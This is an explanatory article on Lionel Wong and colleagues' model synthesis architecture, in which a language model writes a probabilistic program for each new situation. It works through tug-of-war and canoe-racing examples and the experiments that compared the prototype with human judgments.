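# Lionel Wong on open-world cognition as on-demand synthesis of probabilistic models

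## Mental models, probabilistic programs and Wong's 2023 framework

A spectator at an amateur boat race knows that one crew has won both its races this week. Just before the next race, a friend mentions that the crew's strongest rower slept badly, and the spectator now thinks the crew is more likely to lose. The spectator makes this adjustment in a second or two, using knowledge of sleep, rowing and this week's results, although nobody taught them a rule for how sleep affects boat races.

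In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues proposed that people handle unfamiliar situations by building a small mental model of each one and reasoning with it. They called any system that works this way a model synthesis architecture (MSA), and built one in which a language model writes a short program for each situation.

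Lionel Wong and Katherine Collins share first authorship of the paper. Its general hypothesis comes from the 2023 dissertation of Tyler Brooke-Wilson, one of its two senior authors. Wong, who also goes by Lio, studied computer science at Stanford and earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive science at MIT in 2024. Joshua Tenenbaum, the paper's other senior author, was one of Wong's thesis advisors. The thesis, *From Words to Worlds*, won the Cognitive Science Society's dissertation prize. Wong is now a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and joins Brown University as an assistant professor in 2027.

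### Mental models and Bayesian inference

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people carry small models of the world in their heads and use them to try things out. A mental model is an internal representation whose parts and relations mirror some part of the world, so a person can use it to make predictions about that part. A mental model of the boat race contains rowers, each with some strength, and boats whose speed depends on who sits in them. Replacing one rower in the model changes the predicted speed, roughly as it would change the real boat's speed. The model also makes judgments depend on one another. Someone who decides that Alice is very strong should expect her boat to do well, and should give a little less credit to whoever rowed with her when it won.

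Craik's idea doesn't specify how confident a reasoner should be. Bayesian models of cognition address this by adding probabilities. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, dates this research programme to the late 1990s. In these models, the reasoner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways things might be. The reasoner then updates it on evidence by conditioning, which restricts the model to the cases that fit the observations. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

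In a made-up example, 50 of 100 rowers are strong and 50 are weak. Strong rowers win 80 per cent of their races and weak ones 40 per cent, so if everybody races once there are 40 strong winners and 20 weak ones. A reasoner who hears that a particular rower won looks only at the 60 winners. Two thirds of them are strong, so the probability that this rower is strong rises from one half to two thirds.

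Researchers have built models on this principle for physical prediction, causal judgment, word learning and guessing what other people want, and in many of these tasks the models' answers closely match people's. But each model works only in the domain it was designed for.

### Probabilistic programs

Counting winners by hand stops being practical once there are teams, several matches and people who do not always try. A probabilistic program is code that includes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over possible situations. One run of the code produces one imaginary tournament, and the next run produces a different one. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, give a program for tug-of-war that comes to five lines in simplified notation:

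```
strength(person)       = random, bell curve with mean 10, spread 3   (one draw per person)
effort(person, match)  = 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0.5       (new draw each match)
winner(A, B, match)    = the team with the larger total of strength × effort
condition:  winner(Bob+Mary, Sue+Bill, match 1) is Bob+Mary
query:      strength(Bob)
```

All the randomness is in the first two lines. A person's strength stays the same from match to match, but in each match there is a one in ten chance that they pull at half strength. The fourth line is the observation, and the fifth is the question to be answered.

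A computer can answer the question by rejection sampling. It runs the first three lines many times, discards every run in which Bob and Mary lose, and records Bob's strength in the remaining runs. Those values are a sample from the posterior. Their mean is about 11, up from 10 before the evidence. The increase is small because winning one match with a partner is only weak evidence of strength. If Bob wins in a team of three against a team of six, the mean rises to about 13. Rejection sampling is simple and general, but it is very slow when the evidence is improbable, because the computer discards nearly every run.

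The three definitions apply to any person, to teams of any size and to any number of matches, whereas an older formalism such as the Bayesian network needs a fixed list of variables (Bob's strength, Mary's strength and so on) in advance. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg drew on this flexibility in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, where they hypothesized that concepts such as strength or winning are like pieces of probabilistic code, which people combine to form thoughts much as a programmer combines functions. Earlier symbolic theories of thought allowed such combination but had little room for uncertainty, while network models could represent uncertainty but didn't let concepts be combined freely. The hypothesis concerns what people represent and which inferences follow from it, not how the mind carries out those inferences. In the tug-of-war experiments that supported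 it, the researchers wrote the code themselves.

### Rational meaning construction

People usually hear about a tournament in sentences, which someone has to turn into lines like the fourth and fifth above. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) presented a framework called rational meaning construction, which uses a language model to translate sentences into probabilistic code and Bayesian inference to reason.

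Their translator was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, and the programming language was Church, which Goodman and colleagues also used for their examples. The prompt contained the whole program for the domain, a handful of sample translations and, on the last line, the new sentence. Codex then continued with a line of Church. A person marked each sentence as an observation or a question. Observations became condition statements and questions became queries. For each query, the inference engine simulated 1,000 situations consistent with everything said so far and returned a distribution over answers.

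In the running example, Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then the two of them together. Inference puts Josh a little less than one standard deviation above the average player and gives a newcomer called Gabe a 24 per cent chance of beating him. Gabe then wins, and the estimate of his strength depends on what else the conversation has included. It is higher if Josh is rarely lazy than if he often slacks off, because in the second case Josh may have lost by not trying. This difference follows from conditioning, without anyone having written a rule for it.

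The translation step involves some judgment. None of the first sentences about Josh's matches contains the words "won" or "against", yet Codex maps them all to the program's function for winning against someone. Vague words need a number, so "pretty strong" becomes a strength above 60 (the average here is 50) and "real slackers" becomes laziness above 0.9. Wong and colleagues consider such thresholds reasonable choices with no correct answer. They also point out that the phrase "even working as a team" hints that Lio and Alex worked well together, but the translation loses this because the program has no variable for coordination.

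They repeated the exercise in other domains:

- **Family trees.** After hearing that Charlie is Dana's grandfather and that Charlie's child Blake has two kids, the system gives Blake a better than 80 per cent chance of being Dana's parent. The news that Dana is an only child takes this to zero.
- **Scenes and physics.** Descriptions of mugs and bowls on a table condition a program linked to a graphics engine, which draws scenes that fit the words. A simple physics simulation does the same for colliding balls.
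- **Other people's plans.** A planning algorithm inside the program works out where somebody would go for lunch. If a pizza lover takes a route that leads away from the pizza place, inference can run backwards to the conclusion that the place may be closed.

The paper presents these as teaching examples and checks the answers against intuition, which is a much weaker test than comparing them with measured human judgments.

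### A test with described blocks

Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of that kind the same year in *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds*. They wrote 64 descriptions of a table holding stacks of red and yellow blocks. The easy descriptions used one kind of concept (four red stacks, one yellow). The hard ones combined three or four kinds, including numbers, positions, quantifiers such as "most" and adjectives such as "tall". Each of 160 people read 16 descriptions and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would be on the floor if a bump knocked at least one off the table. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely more red) to 7 (definitely more yellow).

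In the system, Codex translated each description into condition statements. A probabilistic program generated tables that satisfied them, a game physics engine simulated the bump, and the colours on the floor determined a rating on the same seven-point scale. Each rating used ten simulations, in line with an earlier estimate that people mentally run between 5 and 13 on similar problems.

The system's average ratings accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in people's average ratings (an R² of 0.76). Codex reached 0.40 when it answered the question directly, and 0.34 when its prompt also contained ten other descriptions with human answers. The difference was larger on the 24 hardest descriptions, where the system reached 0.69 and neither version of Codex alone correlated significantly with people's ratings.

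Zhang and colleagues then looked at the ten descriptions where the system matched people's judgments worst. Some had an exact answer, such as when half the blocks are yellow and half are red. People gave that answer precisely, while a handful of random simulations gave a less precise result. In others, people seemed to infer more than the description stated. When a description mentioned blocks on the edge of the table, they gave those blocks extra weight, presumably because they assumed nobody would mention the edge unless it mattered. Only one of the ten involved an obvious mistranslation.

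It is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the program itself. The researchers had written a model of this particular table and attached a physics engine to it, and Codex alone had neither. Codex also dates from 2021 and is far behind current language models. The study does support dividing the work between one component that translates and another that simulates. However, the researchers had decided beforehand what was worth simulating, so that choice was not left to the translator.

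### What the 2023 work left open

The later part of the 2023 paper goes further than the block study in this respect. Wong and colleagues first had Codex add new words to the family-tree program. Given a one-sentence definition of each, Codex wrote functions for "pibling", a parent's sibling, and *pāan'i*, a Northern Paiute word for a father's sister. They had found the Paiute word in a century-old manuscript, and a Google search for it returned no results.

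Then they replaced the tug-of-war program in the prompt with an unrelated one about coughs and colds, and explained tug-of-war in plain English. Strength varies widely from person to person. Each person is lazy some percentage of the time. A team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, except that a lazy member contributes half of theirs. The team that pulls harder wins. Codex translated these sentences, one at a time, into a program equivalent to the hand-written one except for names and numerical settings.

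A language model was already writing whole world models in 2023, so that is not what is new in the 2025 paper. But whoever wrote the explanation of tug-of-war had already decided what mattered, and named every variable and dependency the program needs. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that people can usually follow talk about the world without such careful preparation. Tenenbaum draws a similar distinction between using language to carry thoughts from one mind to another, as in the 2023 framework, and using it within a single mind to help assemble a model for a new situation from pieces of old models.

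The boat race calls for the second. Suppose someone changes the five-line program from pulling to rowing, then tries to enter the news that a rower slept badly. The program has no variable for sleep, and conditioning cannot add one, because it only discards runs and the remaining runs have the same variables as before. A translator could drop the sentence, as Codex dropped the hint about teamwork, or it could use the closest existing variable and record low effort. Recording low effort might give a passable forecast of the race but a quite unfair answer to whether the rower was trying. The difficulty comes from new kinds of cause, not new rowers, since the program's definitions cover any person.

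Adding sleep to the program in advance only postpones the problem, because the next remark may be about an old oar, a headwind or a quarrel in the boat, and the list has no end. The program also can't include everything a person knows, since inference over all of it would be far too slow. In *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, Lew, Tessler and colleagues describe the vastness of common-sense knowledge as an obstacle both for engineers building reasoning systems and for psychologists trying to explain how people reason.

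This is a version of the frame problem. The name originally referred to a narrower puzzle in logic about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Here it means the broader problem of finding what is relevant among everything one knows without first going through all of it. Open-world reasoning, the "open-world cognition" of the 2025 title, is reasoning in which nobody has fixed the relevant variables in advance.

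Earlier work had made progress on part of this problem. Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman described in 2015 how a small causal model can stand in for a larger one, and Mark Ho and coauthors found in 2022 that people plan as if they were using simplified models of a task. Wong and colleagues argued in 2025 that neither line of work explains much about how a mind arrives at the small model. The 2023 paper had listed this as an open question, along with the more awkward question of whether the many small models a person builds approximate, even in principle, reasoning in a single larger model of the world.

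## How the architecture builds a model and draws an answer from it

According to the MSA hypothesis, the mind waits until it knows the situation, then builds a model containing only the variables that seem relevant. The model can therefore include the news that a rower slept badly, which a fixed program has no way to represent. Brooke-Wilson, now an assistant professor at Yale, developed the idea in the MIT dissertation *Bounded Rationality as a Strategy for Cognitive Science*.

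Building the model is supposed to provide global relevance, meaning that anything a person knows can enter the model if it bears on the problem. Reasoning inside the model provides local coherence, because all the judgments about one problem come from the same model. This consistency is limited, since a person could build one model of tired rowers on Monday and a conflicting one on Friday.

### From everything a person knows to one small model

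Wong and colleagues write the hypothesis as a chain of approximations. Let K be everything the reasoner knows and A the answers to the questions at hand. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would work out the probability of each answer given the task and all of K. That is far too much computation, and most of K makes no difference to a boat race anyway. So the reasoner makes two substitutions:

```
P(A | task, K)  ≈  P(A | task, K')  ≈  P(A | M)
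```

K' is the relevant part of K, and M is the ad hoc model built from it. For the boat race, K' might include the fact that tired people row more slowly. M has to specify the probability that a rower is tired, how much tiredness slows a rower, and how speed affects who wins. A reasoner may overlook something relevant when selecting K', or may select the right things and connect them wrongly in M.

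Many models could fill the role of M. The hypothesis is that the reasoner considers several candidates and keeps the one with the highest usefulness score:

```
M  =  the candidate Mi with the largest Φ(Mi, task)
```

The score Φ might, for example, weigh a model's expected accuracy against the computation it requires. Two earlier papers developed such scores.

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, start from a full causal model P and look for the smaller model P* that minimizes KL(P ‖ P*) + cost(P*). The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information about the answer is lost by using P* in place of P. In one example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, which suggests she has her bicycle with her, although she may just have lost her usual gloves. With one choice of numbers, the full model gives a 67 per cent chance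 that she has the bicycle. A smaller model that leaves out the lost gloves gives 96 per cent, which is badly overconfident. But leaving them out can be sensible even before counting the effort saved, because someone who guesses by drawing a single sample is right 66 per cent of the time with the smaller model, against 56 per cent with the full one.

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) applied a similar idea to mazes. It scores a simplified maze by the value of the plan it leads to, minus a penalty for each obstacle included. After steering a dot through mazes with seven obstacles each, people reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to this score. Ho, Abel and colleagues say that explaining how people find such a good simplification was beyond the paper's scope.

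Both scores require a full representation of the situation, which a spectator at a boat race doesn't have. Icard and Goodman need the full model to compute their divergence, and Ho and colleagues evaluate each plan in the actual maze, with every obstacle included. An MSA has to evaluate a small model without a large one to compare it with, and the 2025 prototype uses a language model for most of that evaluation.

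### One sentence, from text to code

The prototype uses Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and writes its programs in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript. Its test material, the Model Olympics, is a set of short sports stories with questions. For some stories, participants played sports commentator and added a detail of their own. One wrote that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle while beating Avery in the first tug-of-war match, which limited Kay's pulling from then on.

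**Parsing.** The language model translates each sentence into a line of code. For this one, slightly simplified, it wrote:

```
condition( pulled_muscle_in_shoulder(kay, match 1)  and  beat(kay, avery, match 1) )
```

Both functions are placeholders that a later stage has to define. The questions become placeholders too, such as a call for Kay's strength rank among 100 athletes. The line records that Kay won and got hurt but leaves out the remark about pulling less afterwards. That remark belongs in the model's definitions because it describes how injuries work.

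Next the language model writes a few paragraphs of background knowledge about the situation in plain English. It writes that strength varies widely between athletes, that stronger athletes probably try harder, and that pulled muscles are rare and affect later matches. It also writes that how hard somebody pulls depends on strength, goes down after an injury, and is multiplied by effort.

Along with the description, the language model lists the variables and what each one depends on. In a tug-of-war, for example, how hard a player pulls depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries, and which team wins depends on how hard both teams pull. Wong and colleagues included this list because the finished programs followed the descriptions more accurately with it.

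**The program.** The language model then turns the description into code and defines all the placeholders. The part that concerns Kay's shoulder comes to this in simplified notation:

```
pulled_muscle(athlete, match) = true with probability 0.05
pull(athlete, match)          = strength(athlete)
                                × 0.7 if the athlete has pulled a muscle
                                × effort(athlete, match) / 100
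```

The language model guessed the figures 0.05 and 0.7. The story states that Kay was hurt, so the 0.05 doesn't affect that conclusion. It does affect the other athletes, because any of them who loses now has a small chance of having an injury that nobody mentioned.

**Inference.** Finally, the prototype answers the questions by rejection sampling, which runs the program repeatedly and keeps only the runs that match the story. This is slow when people add unusual details. Kay pulls a muscle in one run out of 20 and wins in roughly half of those, so only about one run in 40 matches both details, even before the other results in the story are checked. For the stories with added details, the researchers collected 500 matching runs per program instead of the usual 1,000 because sampling took so long.

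The pipeline is designed to generate candidates at every stage and pass on the best. In the experiments, it produced one parse, eight background descriptions with their dependency lists, and one program. There was only one parse to score, and the check on the program tested only whether it ran and returned answers. The pipeline therefore selected only among the eight descriptions, using the language model's ratings of text it had written itself. Nothing in the pipeline measures how accurate the finished model is, or whether it matches the chosen description. These ratings and checks are far from the usefulness score in the theory.

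The main change from the 2023 framework is the order of the stages. The 2023 translator started from a finished program, but here the sentences are parsed first, and the program then has to define whatever the parses need. When a commentator wrote that Kay had slept too little and could barely stay awake, one parse created variables for both sleep and staying awake, while a second parse of the same sentence included only sleep. The prototype also has to generate the plain-English explanations that people wrote for the 2023 translator.

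### What the program does with Kay's win

A small, made-up version of the program shows what inference adds. Kay and Avery each have a strength of 60 or 100, with equal probability. Each pulls at full effort with probability 0.8 and at half effort with probability 0.2. Pull is strength times effort, the higher pull wins, and a tie counts as no win. Avery's pull is therefore 100 or 60 with probability 0.4 each, and 50 or 30 with probability 0.1 each.

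If Kay is uninjured, the ways of winning are these:

| Kay | Probability | Pull | Chance that Avery pulls less | Probability of this case and a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, full effort | 0.4 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Strong, half effort | 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weak, full effort | 0.4 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Weak, half effort | 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Kay wins with probability 0.24 + 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from cases where Kay is strong. Learning that Kay won therefore raises the probability that Kay is strong from 0.50 to 0.25 / 0.33 = 0.76.

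The same win changes the estimate of Avery's effort. A strong Avery at half effort pulls 50 and loses to a Kay who pulls 60 or 100, and the probability of this case is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A weak Avery at half effort pulls 30 and loses to a Kay who pulls more than 30, and the probability of this case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability that Avery was at half effort therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.17 / 0.33 = 0.52.

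Now suppose we know that Kay pulled with an injury that multiplies pull by 0.7. The four pulls in the table become 70, 35, 42 and 21. A strong Kay still beats the same opponents. A weak Kay at full effort now pulls 42, which beats an Avery who pulls 30 but no longer beats one who pulls 50, so the third row falls from 0.08 to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The total falls to 0.29, and the probability that Kay is strong becomes 0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86.

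In this model, strong and weak athletes are equally likely to get hurt, so the injury alone is not evidence of how strong Kay is. It matters because it makes the win harder to explain if Kay is weak.

### Where the program writing breaks

Correct arithmetic still gives a wrong answer if the program is wrong, and when the researchers read the code, they found that some programs did not match their own descriptions. A description might say that a canoe team's speed is the average of its rowers' speeds, but the code did not always take an average. Such a program still runs, so it passes the final check.

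Kay's program may contain a subtler case. According to its description, a pulled muscle affects only later matches, but the code calls the helper function `any_previous_time_inclusive`, and "inclusive" suggests that the current match counts too. If it does, the program treats Kay as already weakened in the match against Avery. In the small example, the result is 0.76 under one reading and 0.86 under the other.

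The helper function comes from a library of time functions that Wong and colleagues added to the prototype. Commentators often wrote about time, for instance that Kai was fast until an ankle injury in match 4, and the prototype could not represent this properly. With the library and an example of its use, it could handle effects before, during and after an event. The language model supplied the injury and its effect, but the researchers did have to foresee one very general kind of information, that matches come in an order.

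This was part of the prototype's wider dependence on examples. At each stage the prompt contains worked examples from sports other than the one in the story, and the new programs tended to stay close to them. The prototype could often rearrange the parts of a canoe-racing program into one for another sport, but it had much more trouble inventing a part that none of the examples contained. The programs it wrote for a story were also less varied than people's judgments suggested they should be.

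*Medical Model Synthesis Architectures* (Collins, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes Wong and Brooke-Wilson, reports similar problems with a slightly newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers applied the same pipeline to four short descriptions of a patient with chest pain. Of 20 programs per description, between 8 and 15 compiled. Some contained a correct line for the patient's symptoms but had it commented out, so the computer ignored it. Such a program runs without an error but gives a diagnosis that ignores the symptom. The researchers added an automatic step to restore these lines.

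Wong and colleagues expected larger or specially trained models to reduce some of these problems. Both Llama models are now well behind the best available, and ordinary coding mistakes are weak evidence about MSAs in general. The trouble with inventing new parts is more serious for the theory because, according to the theory, open-world reasoning consists of inventing them.

### One program or many

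The prototype writes ten programs for each story and treats each as a different simulated person, on the hypothesis that a person settles on a single conception of the situation and reasons within it. The researchers pool the results only to compare the whole simulated group with the human group, not to make any one simulated person's answer more reliable. They leave open whether real individuals combine several models.

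Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, had a different aim, helping people who have data but cannot write a statistical model. The method asks a language model for many programs, usually 1,024, runs inference in each and averages the answers. Each program's weight is proportional to its marginal likelihood, the probability that it gave to the observed data before seeing them. If x is the data, z the unknown quantity and m a program, then:

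```
P(z | x)  ≈  sum over programs m of  w(m) × P(z | x, m),    with w(m) proportional to P(x | m)
```

In one test, a user has recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wants a forecast for the next day. Many of the programs treat the days as independent and predict a chance of rain near 0.36. Others assume that tomorrow tends to resemble today and predict about 0.67. A plain average of all the programs gives 0.57, but the weighted average gives 0.79 because nearly all the weight goes to one program that tracks patterns over several days.

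This concentration is common. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated 250 programs for each of three tasks on predicting losses from natural disasters. Domke's rule gave one program at least 99.8 per cent of the weight every time. Their alternative, which chooses weights by how well the combination predicts held-out data, spread the weight over two or three programs and predicted about as well as Domke's rule. With enough data, then, averaging can rely on a single program much as the prototype's simulated person does, except that the program is chosen from hundreds using the data.

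A sports story contains far less data. The two readings of Kay's injury can be written as two programs. The one in which the injury starts to matter after the first match gave Kay's win a probability of 0.33, and the other gave it 0.29. Weighting the programs by these figures puts the probability that Kay is strong at 0.81, the same as a plain average. A single result provides little evidence for one program over the other, so for short stories it matters more which programs the language model writes than how they are weighted.

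Applying Domke's weights to the prototype would also raise a difficulty that does not arise in his own problems, where the user fixes the format of the data and every program has to predict the same numbers. In the prototype, the observations depend on the parse. One program recorded both Kay's lack of sleep and the struggle to stay awake, while another recorded only the lack of sleep. The first would tend to get a lower weight because it has one more fact to account for, even though its parse of the sentence is more complete.

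Equal weights also cause problems, as the medical study found. Collins and colleagues pooled the results of all the programs that ran for each patient description. When the description mentioned a clicking noise in the chest, 4 of the 10 working programs included a collapsed lung among the possible causes. The pooled probability of a collapsed lung therefore depends partly on how many programs included it. The physician who reviewed the results also objected to the high probability of "other", which isn't a usable diagnosis. In each program, "other" covered whatever the program didn't list by name, so it could include a condition that another program listed.

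## The sports experiments that compared the system with people

A language model can write working programs even if people reason very differently, so Wong and colleagues compared the prototype with people. They gave the Model Olympics stories to both, and to systems that don't synthesize programs.

### From tug-of-war to three sports

The stories are based on the tug-of-war studies behind the probabilistic language of thought, in which people read the results of a small tournament and answered one question about it. Tug-of-war works well for this because a few results can support many conclusions of varying strength. For example, losing in a team of two is stronger evidence of weakness than losing in a team of eight. Goodman and colleagues noted that a loss would be weaker evidence if the loser had received a distracting text message during the match, but their five-line program has no variable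 for text messages.

Model Olympics adds two sports to tug-of-war. In canoe racing, a boat's speed is the average of its rowers' speeds, and each rower's speed depends on strength and effort. The biathlon combines skiing, which depends on strength, with shooting, where an athlete's accuracy changes from round to round. In all three sports, one lasting quality and one changeable quality determine the result. The researchers included canoe racing because Llama's training data may have included published tug-of-war problems, but not these canoe races.

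Each story follows one of 16 tournament patterns. Twelve come from the original studies, and the other four contain odd results, such as a single loss by someone who usually wins. One tug-of-war story begins, "In the first match, Peyton and Avery lost to Blake and Casey." The four then swap partners, and Peyton loses with Blake and then with Casey, so Peyton has lost all three matches and everyone else has lost only one.

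Eight questions follow. Three are about where Peyton, Avery and Blake would rank in strength among 100 random athletes, and three are about how much effort each put into the second match. The last two are about who would win a new match, and by how much, if a newcomer called Gale replaced Casey. The answers should depend on one another. For example, someone who thinks Peyton tried hard in the second match should rate Peyton's strength lower and expect Peyton's side to struggle against Gale's.

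Participants answered each question by clicking five times on a scale from 0 to 100. They could put all five clicks in one place if they were nearly certain, or divide them between two possibilities if they were torn.

### Three experiments with less and less guidance

In Experiment 1, the background to each story was a prose version of a program the researchers had written for that sport. It explained that strength varies widely, that people usually pull fairly hard, and how strength and effort combine. There were 18 stories, six for each sport. There were 78 participants according to the main text and 76 according to the supplement. Each participant judged two stories per sport, so about 25 people judged each story. They typically took a little over two minutes to answer the questions on one story.

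Experiment 2 used the same 18 tournaments with new names and 80 participants. This time the background mentioned strength and effort (or accuracy) but left out how much they vary and exactly how they combine. People's answers were still similar to those in Experiment 1, so they probably filled in much the same details themselves. The similarity was weaker for canoe racing, where people seem to have had their own ideas about what makes a boat fast.

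The prototype's answers changed much less. The table shows how well its answers in Experiment 1 predict its own answers in Experiment 2, as an R² between 0 and 1:

| Question | Tug-of-war | Canoe racing | Biathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Effort or accuracy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| New matches | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Wong and colleagues suspect that the synthesized programs were too alike. The worked examples in the prompts may partly explain this. When a tug-of-war story omitted how strength and effort combine, the language model could adapt the answer from the canoe-racing example, whereas the people in Experiment 2 had no such examples.

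Experiment 3 introduced causes that the researchers had not chosen. Twenty participants read stories with sparse backgrounds and answered the questions. They then wrote the commentary, adding a detail that would make a given result in one of the new matches more or less likely, and answered the question about that result again. They wrote 81 comments, and the researchers kept nine.

The researchers first excluded writers whose own forecast had not moved in the requested direction, along with spam, suspected language-model output and comments longer than one sentence. From the rest, they chose comments about one athlete and one new event or fact, such as Ness having just had an energy drink or Avery competing despite a stomach virus. This ruled out comments about general conditions, such as rain.

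The filter makes the test much narrower than the term "open world" suggests. A program can represent a stomach virus with one extra line that reduces one athlete's speed. Rain falls on both crews, so to predict who benefits, the program would need something new, such as how well each crew copes with rough water. All nine comments were also relevant, because each writer had set out to change a forecast and had at least changed their own. They therefore don't test whether an MSA can leave out of its model the many details people hear in everyday life that make no difference.

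Some comments that passed the filter still did not add a new cause to the program. One writer described Quinn as a newcomer with far fewer hours on the water than anyone else. The prototype's program defined an inexperienced racer as someone whose strength and effort are both below a threshold. Conditioning on Quinn's inexperience lowers the forecast for Quinn's boat, which is sensible. But the program cannot represent a strong, keen athlete who has never learned to paddle, which is probably what many readers would imagine.

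Twenty new people judged all nine stories, five about tug-of-war and four about canoe racing. The researchers had piloted this experiment before the other two, so its tournaments differ slightly and include some easier matches between single athletes.

### What the prototype was compared with

Experiments 1 and 2 used the hand-written programs, one per sport, as a comparison. These programs could not be used in Experiment 3 because they had no variables for viruses or energy drinks. All three experiments included the two language-model-only baselines, which used the same Llama model as the prototype. One answered directly and the other reasoned in writing first. Both gave five numbers for each question, to match the five clicks, and each system answered as ten simulated participants.

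The baseline that reasons in writing differs from the prototype in its prompts as well as in lacking a program, though Wong and colleagues treat it as a version of the prototype without the program. The prototype's prompts included the researchers' own models of the two other sports and of a diving competition. In Experiments 1 and 2, they also included a model of a student exam. According to the supplement, the baselines' prompts consisted of the instructions for human participants, the story and directions for answering, so the baselines had roughly what people had and a good deal less than the prototype. Giving a baseline the same worked examples would help to show how much of the prototype's advantage comes from running a program and how much from the examples.

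The researchers compared answers in two ways. For R², they averaged the people's answers and the system's answers to each question, then measured how closely the two averages rose and fell together across questions. A value of 1 means that one set of averages predicts the other perfectly, so a system that always answered 20 points too high could still score 1.

The Wasserstein distance compares the whole spread of answers. The researchers sorted answers into ten equal bins along the scale and calculated how far the system's answers would have to move, on average, to match people's. Suppose half of people's answers are in bin 2 and half are in bin 8, while all of the system's answers are in bin 5. The averages are the same, but every answer has to move three bins, so the distance is 3.

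People disagree with one another, which limits how well any system can predict them. To estimate this limit, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves and compared the halves. This standard is slightly lenient because data from half a sample are noisier than data from the full one. In Experiment 3, each half contained only ten people.

Both measures combine the answers of everybody who judged a story, but local coherence is a property of one person's answers. If half the participants decide that Peyton is weak and the other half decide that Peyton was lazy, the combined answers can look like those of one reasoner who is unsure which is true. The eight linked questions could help show whether individuals are coherent. If they are, the people who rate Peyton's effort highest should tend to rate Peyton's strength lowest. The reported analyses all combine participants,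 so they do not test this prediction.

### Results by sport

In all three experiments, the prototype was about as close to people as people were to each other. Its R² with people generally fell within the range for the random halves. The distances led to a similar conclusion, as did a second distance measure that ignores how far apart the bins are. In Experiments 1 and 2, the prototype also did about as well as the hand-written programs, although nobody had given it a program for the sport.

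The range for the random halves was wide because the human answers were noisy. A system can fall within a wide range and still be wrong about many individual questions, so the comparison with the baselines is more informative.

In the first two experiments, the prototype's advantage over the baselines was larger in canoe racing than in tug-of-war, even though the two sports work in almost the same way. A plausible explanation is that the baselines benefited from published tug-of-war problems and had no similar help with canoes. The researchers did not test this directly, for instance by checking what Llama had memorized.

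In the biathlon, the prototype and the baselines matched people about equally well, although Wong and colleagues report in the NeurIPS abstract that the prototype beat the base language model across all experiments. They suggest that participants knew little about the biathlon, while the language model behind both kinds of system contained knowledge of how it works. Everyone in Experiment 1 judged tug-of-war first, then canoe racing, then the biathlon, so differences between the sports could also partly reflect practice or fatigue.

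The researchers also tried a fourth sport, synchronized diving, but removed it from the analysis because participants seemed confused and agreed very little with each other. This was reasonable because there was hardly any shared human pattern to predict. However, the results therefore leave out a sport that confused people, even though the theory is meant to cover unfamiliar situations.

The prototype's advantage was largest in Experiment 3. This result matters most for the MSA hypothesis because the stories contain details that a fixed program cannot represent. It comes from 20 people and nine stories, with 72 questions in total. Experiment 3 also left out the biathlon, where the baselines had done as well as the prototype, so the fairest comparison is with the tug-of-war and canoe results from the earlier experiments.

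It is also unclear how much the comments contributed. The 20 judges never saw the stories without them, and many of the questions concern athletes the comment doesn't mention. The researchers could have run the hand-written programs on these stories with the comments deleted. If those programs had matched people nearly as well as the prototype did, most of the prototype's advantage would come from ordinary reasoning about wins and losses. If they had done much worse, that would be good evidence that adding new variables matters.

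### Overreacting to one upset

In the abstract for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Wong and colleagues report that the baselines miss "key hallmarks of rational inference". Their main example is how the baselines respond to a surprising result. In one canoe story, athlete A's boat usually beats athlete C's but loses once, in the fourth race. People judged C weaker than average, but both baselines judged C particularly strong and expected C's boat to beat A's in a new race.

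Something similar happened in a biathlon story. Athletes Q and L beat athlete N in four of five rounds, but the baselines still tended to predict that N would win the next one. They made this error even though they did as well as the prototype on biathlon overall.

The made-up program for Kay and Avery shows why one upset should usually change little. In that program, a strong athlete beats a weak one with probability 0.84 and loses with probability 0.16. If two athletes are equally strong, each wins with probability 0.16 and the rest of their matches are ties. Suppose A beats C three times and then loses once. Each combination of strengths is equally likely beforehand, so only the probability of these results matters:

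```
A strong, C weak:          0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.16      = 0.0948
A weak, C strong:          0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.84      = 0.0034
equally strong (2 cases):  2 × 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16  = 0.0013

P(A is stronger)  =  0.0948 / (0.0948 + 0.0034 + 0.0013)  =  0.95
```

This probability was 0.98 before the upset, so the loss barely changes it. The probability that A pulled at half effort in the lost match changes much more, rising from 0.20 to 0.97, because a strong athlete in this program can lose to a weak one only by slacking off. A reasoner without a separate variable for effort would have to attribute the loss to strength, and would revise its opinion of A and C too far.

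Wong and colleagues suggest that the explicit model protects the prototype in roughly this way. They call their analysis tentative, and they based it on examples they picked out from reading the answers. A count across all the stories with upsets would show how common the error is.

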